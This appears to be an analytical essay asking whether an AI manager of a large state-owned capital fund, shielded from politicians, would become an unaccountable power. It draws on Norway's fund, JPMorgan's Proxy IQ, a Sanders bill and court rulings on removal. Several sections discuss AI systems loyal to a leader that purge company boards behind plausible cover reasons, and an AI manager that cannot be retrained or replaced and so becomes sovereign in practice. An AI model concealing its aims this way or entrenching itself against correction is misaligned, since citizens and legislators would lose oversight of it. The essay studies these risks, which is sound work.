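# Does Insulating an AI Manager of Public Capital Create an Unaccountable Economic Power?

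## What an insulated AI manager of public capital would be

A public capital fund is a state-owned fund that holds company shares and other productive assets, such as buildings and power grids, on behalf of all of a country's citizens. Smaller versions, usually called sovereign wealth funds, already exist. Norway's, the largest in the world, invests the country's oil and gas revenue for future generations, and Alaska's pays dividends. No country has a fund that owns most of its productive capital, and none has put an AI system in charge of a public capital fund. An insulated AI manager would be an AI system that decides what such a fund buys and sells and how it votes its shares, under rules that stop elected officials from directing or removing it at will.

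### Why a state would own the capital

Most households today live mainly on wages. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider what would happen to them if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that together with robots can do most human work, produced immense wealth and took their jobs. Income would go to the owners of the machines and companies, and people with few savings could not support themselves. A milder worry is that many good jobs survive but inequality still grows because the owners' share of total income rises a lot.

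Governments could respond by taxing the owners and sending everyone cash, the scheme that economists call universal basic income, or by providing food, housing and other services free. With a public capital fund, the state owns the shares itself and distributes the dividends. For Trammell and Ho the main difference between these schemes is who controls the capital. Under a basic income, citizens can only vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies that do business within their borders. A state that owns shares can also govern the companies as a shareholder, and it collects its dividends wherever a company moves. (Universal basic capital, which gives each citizen capital of their own, takes the state out of the middle.)

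The interest in control comes from an argument about bargaining power. Workers won political representation partly because employers needed them, and because people who live close together in cities can organize and strike. Once machines do the work, strikes lose their force, and a basic income lasts only as long as the people with power choose to keep paying it. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already make large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labor the market values little, and nothing requires these transfers to stop. Still, they understand why people would want more than a promise. A public fund provides only part of that security, because citizens hold the capital only through the state.

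The main reason to have one fund instead of millions of private portfolios is scale. If only large investors can buy into private companies, a single fund can manage everyone's savings more cheaply than they could themselves. It can also vote all their shares together, whereas millions of small shareholders rarely study company ballots or agree on how to vote. That makes the fund a very large voter, and a person or an AI has to decide how it votes.

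### The example fund

Suppose a fund holds assets worth 60 trillion dollars and 60 percent of the votes in every large company, belongs to 340 million citizens (roughly the population of the United States), and pays out 4 percent of its value each year. The yearly payout is 2.4 trillion dollars. Split equally, that gives each citizen about 7,000 dollars a year, or a little under 600 dollars a month, and a household of four about 28,000 dollars a year. One full-time American worker typically earns well over 28,000 dollars today. So the fund could replace wages only if AI made its assets far more valuable or made living much cheaper, or if other public transfers continued alongside it.

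If the example fund matched the long-run return of Norway's fund, it could sustain a 4 percent payout, but only by a thin margin. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures* puts the Norwegian fund's average return from 1998 to 2025, after inflation and management costs, at 4.3 percent a year. At that rate the example fund would earn about 2.58 trillion dollars a year, pay out 2.4 trillion and grow by 180 billion. Returns also vary a great deal from year to year and quarter to quarter. Norway's fund gained 15 percent in 2025 and lost 1.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The same quarterly loss on 60 trillion dollars would be 1.14 trillion, nearly half a year's payout. Norway also spreads its money over some 7,000 companies around the world, and a fund invested mostly in one country's companies would have less protection against a bad decade at home.

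The fund's voting stake matters at least as much as its money. Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, approve the strategy and decide how much profit to pay out as dividends. Under the usual rules each share carries one vote for every open seat, so a fund with 60 percent of the votes fills every open seat. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind a few candidates. On a board of ten, the other shareholders could then win four seats, and the fund would still have six.

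Norway's fund has nothing like this power. It owns on average 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, according to King (2026), in *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund*. The fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, which is part of the Norwegian central bank, voted at 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025, and nearly four in ten of the resolutions were director elections. It opposed the election of the chair at 339 American companies, about a fifth of those where it voted, because it wants companies to separate that role from the chief executive's. As a minority investor, it cannot tell companies what to do, and its votes serve mainly to make its opinion public. A holder of 60 percent who cast the same votes would have blocked the chair at every company that requires a majority to elect a director.

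### Four decisions a state could delegate

Running a public investment fund means setting its goal, choosing its investments, voting its shares and deciding how much it pays out. A state could give any one of these jobs to an AI system and keep the others, so "an AI runs the fund" can describe very different arrangements.

The goal comes first because the other decisions are judged against it. The mandate sets out the goal and the limits the manager must observe. Norway's finance ministry writes the mandate for the country's fund, asking for the highest possible return with acceptable risk, and parliament backs the broad strategy. Because "acceptable" is vague, the mandate also sets numerical limits, including caps of 7 percent of the fund on unlisted real estate and 2 percent on renewable energy infrastructure. An AI system that wrote its own goal would decide whether the nation's capital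 should serve returns, employment, national defense or lower emissions. One that only interpreted a vague goal would have some of the same power.

Choosing investments seems the most natural task to automate, and in a fund like Norway's each choice has fairly small consequences. The managers stay close to a benchmark index, a list of companies and bonds with fixed weights, and depart from it only within limits. In the example fund, by contrast, a shift of one percentage point would move 600 billion dollars. Selling would also be harder. Norway's managers dropped 58 companies in 2025 because of financial risks linked to governance or sustainability, and other investors could easily buy the shares. A 60 percent owner of a large company would struggle to find a buyer, so it would have to influence the company by voting or by giving or refusing it new money to expand.

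Investors can delegate their votes separately from their investments, as American practice shows. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) recounts that in 1988 the US Department of Labor took the position that voting a pension plan's shares is a fiduciary act, which a manager must perform for the exclusive benefit of the plan's members. Over the following decades, investment firms came to believe that they had to vote on everything, and many turned to proxy advisers, firms that research company ballots and recommend how to vote. Daly argues that this gave a small group of advisers power over company policy without their buying any shares. He heads the investment management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, which is trying to loosen the advisers' hold, so he is a party to the dispute. But whatever his politics, a firm that only gives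 advice can end up deciding votes when its clients have thousands of ballots and little time.

Citizens would notice the payout decision most. In the example fund, a change of one percentage point is worth about 1,765 dollars a year to each person. Raising the payout from 4 to 5 percent would be popular, but if the fund earned Norway's 4.3 percent, it would shrink by about 0.7 percent a year and be about 16 percent smaller after 25 years. Even if a parliament kept this decision for itself, it would not fully control it, because whoever votes the fund's shares would elect the boards that set company dividends.

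### Insulation, and what it protects

Keeping politicians away from these decisions is meant to prevent political capture, in which officeholders use the fund to reward allies, punish opponents or stay in power. A government with 60 percent of the votes in every large company could replace the board of a media company that criticizes it, or keep a factory open in a district it needs to win. Insulation consists of legal or technical rules that stop elected officials from directing, removing or defunding a manager at will.

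Accountability is separate from insulation, and means a duty to explain decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences. A trial judge has a good deal of insulation, because no minister can dismiss the judge over a verdict. The judge also has some accountability, because they must give reasons and a higher court can reverse the ruling. A manager could have only one of these properties, or neither.

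A statute usually insulates a human board by giving its members fixed terms, allowing their removal only for misconduct and guaranteeing the board a budget. This insulation has limits that nobody needs to design. Members' terms end, and members retire or resign in protest. Prosecutors can charge them with theft. A later parliament can also repeal the statute, and the board cannot prevent it.

A statute could also shield an AI manager, most simply by requiring human trustees to carry out its decisions. But it is hard to define what the law protects, because an AI system can behave quite differently after one update to its model, instructions or data, whereas a board member remains the same person throughout a term. If the law kept ministers out but let the developer change the system, it would shift the power to the developer. Insulating an AI manager therefore means restricting everyone who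 can alter it, including the company that built it.

A second way to insulate the system is by contract. A state could sign a long agreement with the company that operates it, with heavy penalties for ending the agreement early or changing the system's instructions. Lawmakers could still break the agreement by paying the penalties, but until they did, the operator would have a strong bargaining position.

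The third kind has no close equivalent for a human board. Engineers could give several holders each a part of the digital keys needed to change the system or move its assets, so that no minister could act alone, or they could build the system so that nobody held such keys. In the latter case, the software would carry on as before even if parliament repealed the law. No state has tried either approach with a public fund, and it is uncertain how much they would achieve, because courts and company registrars decide who counts as a shareholder and could refuse to recognize the system's votes. A technical shield would therefore be strongest where those institutions had also come to depend on the system.

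### How far delegation has gone

Norway's fund uses AI heavily but delegates little to it. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, chief executive Nicolai Tangen (2026) told a parliamentary committee in May that all 680 employees use AI every day and that the fund cut its trading costs by 30 percent between 2023 and 2025, in significant part because of AI. He also cited a productivity gain of more than 20 percent, which is based on employees' own reports. The tools mostly gather and sort information. Since 2025, language models have screened every company on the day it enters the share portfolio and flagged possible links to forced labor, corruption or fraud, often before news agencies or data vendors did. Staff review the findings before deciding anything, and in several cases they sold the shares before the wider market reacted.

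The managers expect to go further. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning and AI, said in March 2026 that some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would in time make limited decisions while people monitored them. The fund was not doing so yet because the tools still made errors, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions but with humans in control*. Tangen also argued for patience because a long-term investor gains less from automated decisions than a high-speed trading firm does. AI already helps time trades, however, by analyzing when to buy or sell. In Norges Bank Investment Management's *A fund for future generations*, the strategy for 2026 to 2028, the managers call themselves "all-in on AI" and add that technology will "augment our judgment, not replace it". The fund is not an insulated AI manager, because people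 make the investment decisions under a mandate from the finance ministry, and the chief executive answers questions in parliament.

JPMorgan's asset management arm has given AI a larger part in proxy voting. In January 2026 it dropped the two dominant proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, for its American votes and moved to its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues), the plan is for the platform to manage the voting, analyze data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers. Erdoes (2026), in *Letter to Shareholders*, dated the full changeover to 1 April and linked it to more than 7 trillion dollars of client assets. Not all of those assets carry votes, since they include bonds and money market funds.

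Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), named staff and committees are formally responsible for votes and must document any departure from the firm's fixed voting rules. Portfolio teams may vote their clients' shares differently from one another, and an outside voting service may still decide for some index-tracking portfolios. Proxy IQ's influence depends on how often busy portfolio managers depart from its recommendations. In the opinion piece *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (2026), communications consultant Torrenzano suggests that the bank may be setting itself up as a new gatekeeper in place of the old ones. If so, the gatekeeper is the bank, which can change or switch off Proxy IQ whenever it likes. Proxy IQ is not an insulated AI manager either, and the money it helps to vote belongs to private clients.

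Kazakhstan has gone furthest, at least formally, in giving an AI a role in managing public capital. In October 2025 its state fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board of directors (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI draws on the fund's internal documents and on board decisions since 2008, and that it can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. The fund calls SKAI an independent director, but it has only one vote on a board of people. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chaired the first meeting in which it took part, and the agenda included the president's directives on large infrastructure projects (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*).

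## The case that politicians are the greater danger

In Kazakhstan, the AI system has one vote on a board chaired by the prime minister, so politicians still have more power than the system does. People who want to insulate a public fund worry about what a government could do with that kind of power over a fund as large as the example fund. Even an ordinary officeholder who badly wanted to win the next election would be tempted to use it.

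### What a government could do with the fund

A president's quickest move would be to change who runs the companies. With 60 percent of the votes, the president's appointees could replace every director whose seat came up at the next annual meeting. At some companies, only a third of directors are elected each year, so gaining a majority would take two meetings. Most executives would adjust long before then. A chief executive who knows the president's people choose the board has good reason to drop a documentary critical of the president, and nobody has to give an order that a journalist or a court could later find.

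The president could also steer capital. Company boards decide where to build factories and data centers, and bank boards set lending policy, so large companies might all decline to invest in a state whose governor is from the other party. The president could put pressure even on a newspaper in which the fund holds no shares, because it still needs advertisers, a bank and a web host, and in the example the fund elects the boards of all the large ones. Directors owe duties to every shareholder, so the holders of the other 40 percent could sue a board that sacrificed profit for political reasons. But a company can usually defend building in one state instead of another as a business decision.

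Threatening the dividend is cruder. If the law promises everyone an equal share, a president can't cut off opponents directly, but can add conditions, identity checks and fraud reviews that fall harder on some places than on others. The example fund pays each citizen about 588 dollars a month. A three-month "fraud review" that stopped payments to a city of one million people that opposes the president would hold back about 1.8 billion dollars. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the year's payout, and the rest of the country would barely notice.

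A government could also raid the fund before an election. Suppose it raises the payout from 4 to 5 percent for one year, which gives a household of four about 7,060 dollars extra. The fund ends up 600 billion dollars smaller than it would have been, which at a 4 percent payout costs each citizen about 71 dollars a year from then on. Few voters would connect that small permanent loss with the large check. A new government would then have to choose between continuing to overspend and taking 7,060 dollars a year away from the same household in its first months in office. (There is also plain theft, as when insiders took billions of dollars from Malaysia's state fund 1MDB.)

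### When the dividend is the only income

Governments already have some of these powers but seldom use them so brazenly in established democracies, partly because most people's income comes from elsewhere. To ruin a critic today, a government has to persuade one employer to fire the person and the next not to hire them. If wages disappeared, one fund would support everyone, and moving to another company wouldn't help because the same fund would control it. The bargaining problem that Trammell and Ho describe would then apply to the state itself, because officials whose fund collects the income from machines could lose the public's cooperation without losing revenue.

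One fair objection is that tens of millions of retirees depend heavily on Social Security, the US federal old-age pension, and presidents have not withheld checks from cities that voted against them. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because a permanent formula sets the benefits, human staff administer them, and working relatives and taxpayers would object loudly if payments stopped.

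Dividends from public funds are often less settled. In Alaska the legislature decides each year how much to pay. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the state's dividend was 3,284 dollars per person in 2022 and 1,000 dollars in 2025. Alaskans with jobs lost a bonus, but the same proportional cut in the example fund would take a household of four from about 28,200 dollars a year to 8,600.

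### The reserve that never bought shares

In the 1930s, Americans argued about political control of a giant public fund, the reserves of Social Security. When Congress created the program in 1935, it planned to collect more in payroll taxes than it paid out in the early years and to save the difference. According to a Hoover Institution history of the reserve, the Senate Finance Committee estimated that it would reach 47 billion dollars by 1980, more than 50 percent above the national debt of 1935. The figure became notorious, and an article in the Social Security Administration's own bulletin complained that critics had "used and misused" it.

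The size mattered because a reserve larger than the national debt couldn't be held entirely in federal bonds unless the government borrowed much more. That helps explain why policymakers discussed putting the money into company shares and corporate bonds, which might have made the federal government one of the country's largest investors. A more recent Hoover Institution essay, which draws on Carolyn Weaver's 1982 book *The Crisis in Social Security*, describes the reaction. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers strongly opposed the idea. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan who supported Social Security, thought a large government portfolio would concentrate too much economic and political power in Washington. In Senate hearings he pressed Arthur Altmeyer, chairman of the Social Security Board, on how the board might eventually invest the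 money and what influence government ownership would have over business. Many supporters of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal economic reforms were uneasy too.

Other opponents worried more about spending. Senator Daniel Hastings of Delaware doubted that anyone could keep so large a sum intact against all the demands on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2016), a history of congressional votes on the program, lists the temptation of "huge reserves" among the opponents' arguments in 1935.

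Congress kept the government out of company ownership by limiting the reserves to special Treasury securities, which are loans to the federal government. In 1938, Vandenberg and his allies on the Finance Committee used a joint advisory council to reopen the question of the reserve. The council recommended adding benefits for workers' dependents and survivors, and by 1939 Congress had largely given up the plan for a big reserve in favor of paying each year's benefits from that year's taxes.

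Politicians of both parties, who knew how Congress worked, expected trouble, but the episode can't show that politicians would have abused a portfolio of shares, because they never got one. Their remedy addressed Vandenberg's concern better than Hastings's, since the Treasury can spend whatever it borrows from a reserve. The example fund couldn't copy this remedy, because its purpose is to own companies and somebody must vote its shares.

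### Senator Sanders's commission

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed a version of such ownership for one industry on 18 June 2026. His bill, which has not become law, would make AI companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each company. His Senate office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent payout could begin with more than $1,000 for every American. The fund would be roughly a ninth the size of the example fund.

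An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the shares. The president would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them. Four nominees, including the chair, would come from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader, and the other three from lists supplied by the speaker of the House. Members would serve five years, no more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". They would have to sell any holdings in the companies and could not work for those companies for five years afterward. The fund's own assets would cover the commission's running costs, so Congress could not cut its funding through the yearly budget.

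These protections are weakest when one party controls the presidency and both chambers. That party would then write every list and make every choice. Its leaders would have to consult the senior minority member of a committee on five of the seats, but they could ignore the advice. The three seats closed to the party's own members could go to friendly independents. Because the bill doesn't stagger the terms, one president could fill all seven seats at once.

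The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill does not rank them. A commissioner who wanted to shut down a product, save a plant or block a merger could nearly always cite one of the five. The commission would cast all the fund's votes and put as many representatives as possible on each company's board, where they would pursue the five goals even against the company's financial interest. Nobody could sue them for this, so other shareholders would lose their usual remedy against a political board. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use them to coordinate competing companies. Congress would still have to pass a law for each yearly payout and would decide how to spend it.

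Sanders's defenders would reply that this is the point of the bill. His office describes a commission that would use its votes to block company decisions that harm the public and promote ones that help it. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a *New York Times* essay, Sanders argues that a handful of billionaires, with almost no democratic input, now decide who will own and control a technology that could change everyone's life, and that the public should decide instead. On this view, a fund managed only for returns would collect dividends but leave the important choices to the same executives.

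The reply works against the view that private control is neutral. Somebody will decide how fast AI companies build and what risks they take, and voters can at least remove a senator. It is less convincing as an answer to the fear of capture, because it equates officeholders with the public. Voters choose a government every few years on a bundle of issues, while the commission would vote on hundreds of company decisions between elections. The bill's party limits and protection from dismissal would be unnecessary if officials could be relied on to act for the public.

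### The rulings of 29 June 2026

Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the US Supreme Court struck down the same protection from dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. The law had allowed presidents to remove the FTC's five members only for the three causes that Sanders's bill lists. In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these causes. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices sided with him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the FTC's members.

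Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single president, who cannot exercise it alone. Officers who help are using the president's power, so the president must be free to dismiss them. Roberts also argued that when one person is in charge, the people know whom to blame "and whom to fire". He added, quoting earlier opinions, that officials insulated from the president often become more dependent on Congress.

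The ruling applies to bodies that exercise executive power. In the FTC's case, the Court cited the agency's power to issue binding rules, judge cases in-house and sue in the government's name. The Court did not decide how far executive power extends, and it recognized that some offices Congress creates have none.

The other case concerned the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". A lower court kept Cook in her job while she sued, and the government asked the justices to suspend that order. They refused by five votes to four.

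Summaries differ on what this settled. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026), written for the National Constitution Center, describes a narrow ruling that Cook had no chance to answer the charges. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) also lists a holding that the governors' protection is constitutional. The majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) supports both accounts. The majority decided the request on the narrow ground that the law entitled Cook to notice and a hearing. It also rejected Justice Clarence Thomas's view, in dissent, that the protection was unconstitutional, and in a footnote it described itself as "upholding the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve as currently structured". The government had not contested the protection's constitutionality, and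 Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the question lay outside the case.

The Court did not decide whether Trump may fire Cook. It asked for a "substantial" cause, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to her duties, and left the facts to the lower courts. Trump may try again if he first gives her notice and a chance to respond.

### Whether the law could protect a fund's commissioners

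No court has considered a commission that runs a public fund, so any answer is an inference from these two opinions. The best argument for protecting its members is that a commission that only votes shares acts as a shareholder rather than a regulator, since it issues no binding rules, judges no cases and prosecutes nobody. Its lawyers could also cite the First and Second Banks of the United States, on which the Court relied in *Cook*. The federal government owned part of both banks, but presidents did not control them.

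That history is less helpful than it looks for a fund that belongs wholly to the state, because such a fund has no private stockholders to choose its directors. Private stockholders chose the directors of the First Bank and 20 of the 25 directors of the Second, while the president appointed the other five and could remove them. A closer ancestor is the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress set up in 1790 to buy back government debt. Most of its members were cabinet secretaries, and the Supreme Court concluded in *Slaughter* that the president could have removed even the other two, the chief justice and the vice president, from that work. Early Congresses therefore seem to have left the president in control of a body that managed public money.

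Sanders's commission would be in a weak legal position. It would sit inside the Treasury, manage shares that the government collects as a tax, and have to use them to promote public safety and environmental goals inside private companies. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, and courts could easily see the commission's work that way. A fund required only to earn returns for citizens would have a better chance, and a fund outside the executive branch, with trustees elected by citizens, would have a better chance still. But neither would be safe, because the Court grounded the central bank's exemption in the history of monetary policy and warned that Congress might not be able to give the bank regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Federal Reserve is,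 for now, the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*.

If the Court struck down the members' protection from removal, the rest of the scheme would probably stand. In earlier cases, it has invalidated only the unlawful limit on removal and left the agency's powers intact. The president could then dismiss at will all seven members of a commission that Congress had expected to be independent and had given half the votes in every large AI company. In his concurrence in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would come to control them.

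Congress could still build obstacles. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members before an agency can act, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. The Senate could also refuse to confirm replacements. But these obstacles could deadlock a fund's commission and keep it from voting its shares. Most companies require holders of a majority of shares to be present before a shareholder meeting can do business. If the commission withheld its 60 percent, elections would fail and the existing directors would normally stay, which might benefit a president who had already installed friendly boards.

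### A staff that never refuses

An AI manager that takes instructions from the commissioners would be as vulnerable to presidential pressure as they are. Without attacking the software or changing the law, the president could dismiss commissioners until the remaining members, or their replacements, agreed to give it new instructions. Congress could write the mandate into statute and forbid partisan votes, but somebody would still have to discover the illegal instructions and go to court. Congress could also bar the commissioners from changing the manager's instructions at all, but then nobody whom the president can dismiss would direct the votes. If voting the shares counts as executive power, the reasoning in *Slaughter* seems to forbid that too.

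Human staff would make this less alarming. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on soldiers to obey, civil servants to process orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter, which spreads power through society without anyone having planned it. AI systems that could do all this work and were loyal to one leader would remove that constraint. In one of the paper's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch that put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks of legality. Officials resign in protest, AI systems take over their work, and the courts let the project go ahead.

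The three researchers expect pressure, especially in government and the military, to make AI systems follow the law, and they do not expect the systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They worry about leaders who push hard against that pressure, and about systems more capable than the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Much of the argument concerns armies, but it also applies to a fund, where an officeholder can gain a great deal without using force.

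Purging company boards for political reasons would take many people today. Norway's fund has 680 employees and votes at more than 10,000 meetings a year. A manager there who was told to remove every director friendly to the opposition would have to involve analysts, lawyers and the staff who cast the votes, and the instruction would probably leak before the voting season ended. A loyal AI manager could do it after one private conversation with the chair of the commission. It could also write a plausible reason for each vote, such as poor attendance or too many outside seats. Real directors often have such faults, so no single vote would look suspicious, and only someone who compared thousands of votes would see the pattern.

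Automation inside the companies would add to this danger. Today, a board that wants to close a television channel for criticizing the government needs managers to carry out the order and journalists to accept it, and either group can make the closure embarrassing and expensive. If AI systems did those jobs, the fund would control much more of what the company did through its choice of directors.

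Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to follow the law and that governments forbid the partisan use of their own systems. They also want several independent suppliers for military AI, and a public fund could do something similar by dividing its votes among managers from different companies. An AI manager built this way might refuse some of the orders that human staff would have refused, such as an order to punish a region, or report them to a court. But it could do so only if the people giving the order couldn't retrain it or switch to a more obedient model. Protecting the fund from a president who has captured the commission would therefore mean preventing the commission from retraining or replacing the AI, and the same limit would apply to any later commission with an honest reason to overrule it.

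## The case that an insulated AI manager would answer to no one

Even if insulation works, and no president or commission can retrain the AI manager or order it to punish a region for how it voted, the fund would still hold 60 percent of the votes in every large company and so decide who runs them. Insulation keeps officeholders from using this power but does not reduce it.

An AI manager could end up with the power and be accountable to nobody even if it followed its mandate honestly and would accept correction from anyone entitled to give it. Whether a real system would behave that well is a separate question. The manager would vote the shares of competing companies, and households and the government would depend on its payouts. Overseers would have little to measure it against, and it would need hardly any human help.

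### One owner behind every competitor

Companies keep their prices down partly because they have different owners. Suppose two airlines fly the same routes, and the first cuts its fares and wins enough passengers to gain 100 million dollars in profit while the second loses 150 million. An investor who owns only the first airline benefits. If the example fund owns 60 percent of the shares in both, it gains 60 million dollars on one and loses 90 million on the other. A manager with a mandate to earn the highest return would count the price war as a loss of 30 million dollars. It could discourage price wars without ever mentioning fares, by electing directors who dislike them and who would hire chief executives who feel the same way.

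Citizens would pay for this as customers. If higher fares cost travelers 100 dollars and all of it became profit, 60 dollars would come back to the fund and 40 would go to private shareholders. Travelers as a group would be worse off, yet the manager would report a better return while keeping to its mandate.

Lawmakers could forbid the manager to coordinate competitors, as Sanders's bill does for its commission. But the manager would still have to choose directors, who decide how much to spend on new plants, how many people to employ and how hard to compete. Even a fund that preferred low prices would be setting prices. If it abstained from voting for directors, the holders of the other 40 percent would control every large company. In an economy with thousands of separate owners, nobody makes these choices for the whole country, but the example fund couldn't avoid making them.

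Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale, without anyone planning it. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. Savers like index funds because they are cheap and spread risk, but the fund company usually casts the votes that come with the shares. *Hidden power of the Big Three* found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three biggest providers, together form the largest shareholder in 88 percent of S&P 500 companies. By 2020 they were casting about a quarter of all votes at those companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020). Coates (2019), in *The Future of Corporate Governance Part I*, called the result "the problem of twelve" because about a dozen people might come to have practical power over most large American companies.

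Such a block of votes can change a company's board. In 2021, a hedge fund with a tiny fraction of Exxon's shares got greener candidates onto the oil company's board by persuading the three index fund companies to support them, according to Harvard Law School's *Outsized control and outsized risk*. The same article reports that the three are on track to own half the stock of all American companies within 15 years. John Bogle, who created the first index fund for ordinary savers, also came to fear that a handful of institutions would one day control the votes at nearly every large American company, according to the Mercatus Center's *Reforming Index Fund Voting*.

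Mallow (2019), of BlackRock, replied to Coates that asset managers are minority shareholders with limited voting power. *Hidden power of the Big Three* gives him some support, since it found that each firm coordinates its votes centrally but generally sides with management. Some critics even complain that the firms use their votes too little. But executives who can count on a quarter of the votes have less to fear from the other shareholders, so even a passive owner of that size affects how companies behave. Mallow's defense wouldn't help the example fund, because the fund is a majority shareholder and there is only one such fund.

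Savers also have some power to leave an index fund company whose votes they dislike, but it is limited. Griffin (2022) pointed out to the Senate banking committee that many of them save through an employer's plan with a single fund provider, so they would have to change jobs to switch. Others would owe capital gains tax if they left. Citizens could not leave the example fund at all, because they have no shares to sell.

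CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* (2026) recommends mirror voting, in which a fund casts its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. It notes that index funds took in twice as much new money as actively managed funds in 2025. In the example fund, mirror voting would take power from the manager, but whoever won a majority of the other 40 percent would decide every vote. An investor with slightly more than 20 percent of a company's shares could then control it, because the public's votes would be added to their own.

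### The cost of dismissing the manager

A parliament that disliked the manager's choices could repeal the law that protects it, unless the manager's designers had used technical means to put it beyond parliament's control. But parliament might not dare to. Whatever the law says, a manager is sovereign in practice if no human institution can redirect, replace or refuse it without consequences that the institution would be unwilling to accept.

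Suppose members of parliament suspect that the manager wastes 0.5 percent of the fund every year. That is 300 billion dollars, or about 880 dollars per citizen. Replacing the manager would leave investors unsure for a while who controlled the boards of most large companies. If share prices fell by 5 percent and stayed there, the fund would lose 3 trillion dollars, equal to ten years of the suspected waste. If the handover interrupted payouts for three months, a household of four would go without about 7,060 dollars. Voters would feel these losses at once, while the savings would come slowly, and only if the suspicion was right.

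The 5 percent figure is invented, and the true cost could be much smaller. But the parliament couldn't know the true cost in advance, and its members would have an election to think about. Each year they could weigh the choice and reasonably decide to leave the manager alone.

If few people earned wages, the government would also depend on the manager, because it would collect little income tax and would rely on the payout or on taxes from companies whose boards the manager elects. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) discuss a state that taxes AI companies and supports its citizens with the money. They warn that this repairs the economy by making everyone more dependent on the state, which no longer needs citizens' taxes and gains economic leverage over them. They don't consider a fund run by an insulated AI system, but their reasoning can be extended to suggest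 that such a fund would pass much of this leverage to the manager, since the state would depend on the fund just as citizens do.

Kulveit and colleagues compare their case with rentier states, countries whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so need less from their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison more crudely, wrongly listing Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, but most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so its experience doesn't show what happens when they stop. Unlike an oil field, the AI manager would also have some influence over how much the government receives, even if parliament set the payout, because it would elect the boards that decide company dividends.

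Dependence could also take a harsher form. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines AI companies so central to the world economy that they could in effect strike against a whole country by denying it critical applications. Although a well-meaning manager would not do that to its own citizens, legislators considering opposing it would still have to ask what would happen if payments stopped for any reason, including an accident.

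Replacing the manager would probably become harder and more expensive over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon take over. The staff of Norway's fund could run it without AI if they had to, though more slowly and at higher cost. A fund that an AI system had managed for twenty years would have no such staff, and few young people would have trained for the profession because nobody was hiring. The fund could realistically replace the system only with another AI system, perhaps from the same developer.

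This falls short of permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a state in which people keep formal authority but have lost effective influence, and counts it as permanent only when they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. A parliament that could dismiss the manager by accepting a bad recession would still have a way to regain it, but would be unlikely to do so for the sake of 300 billion dollars a year.

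### How long a loss could stay hidden

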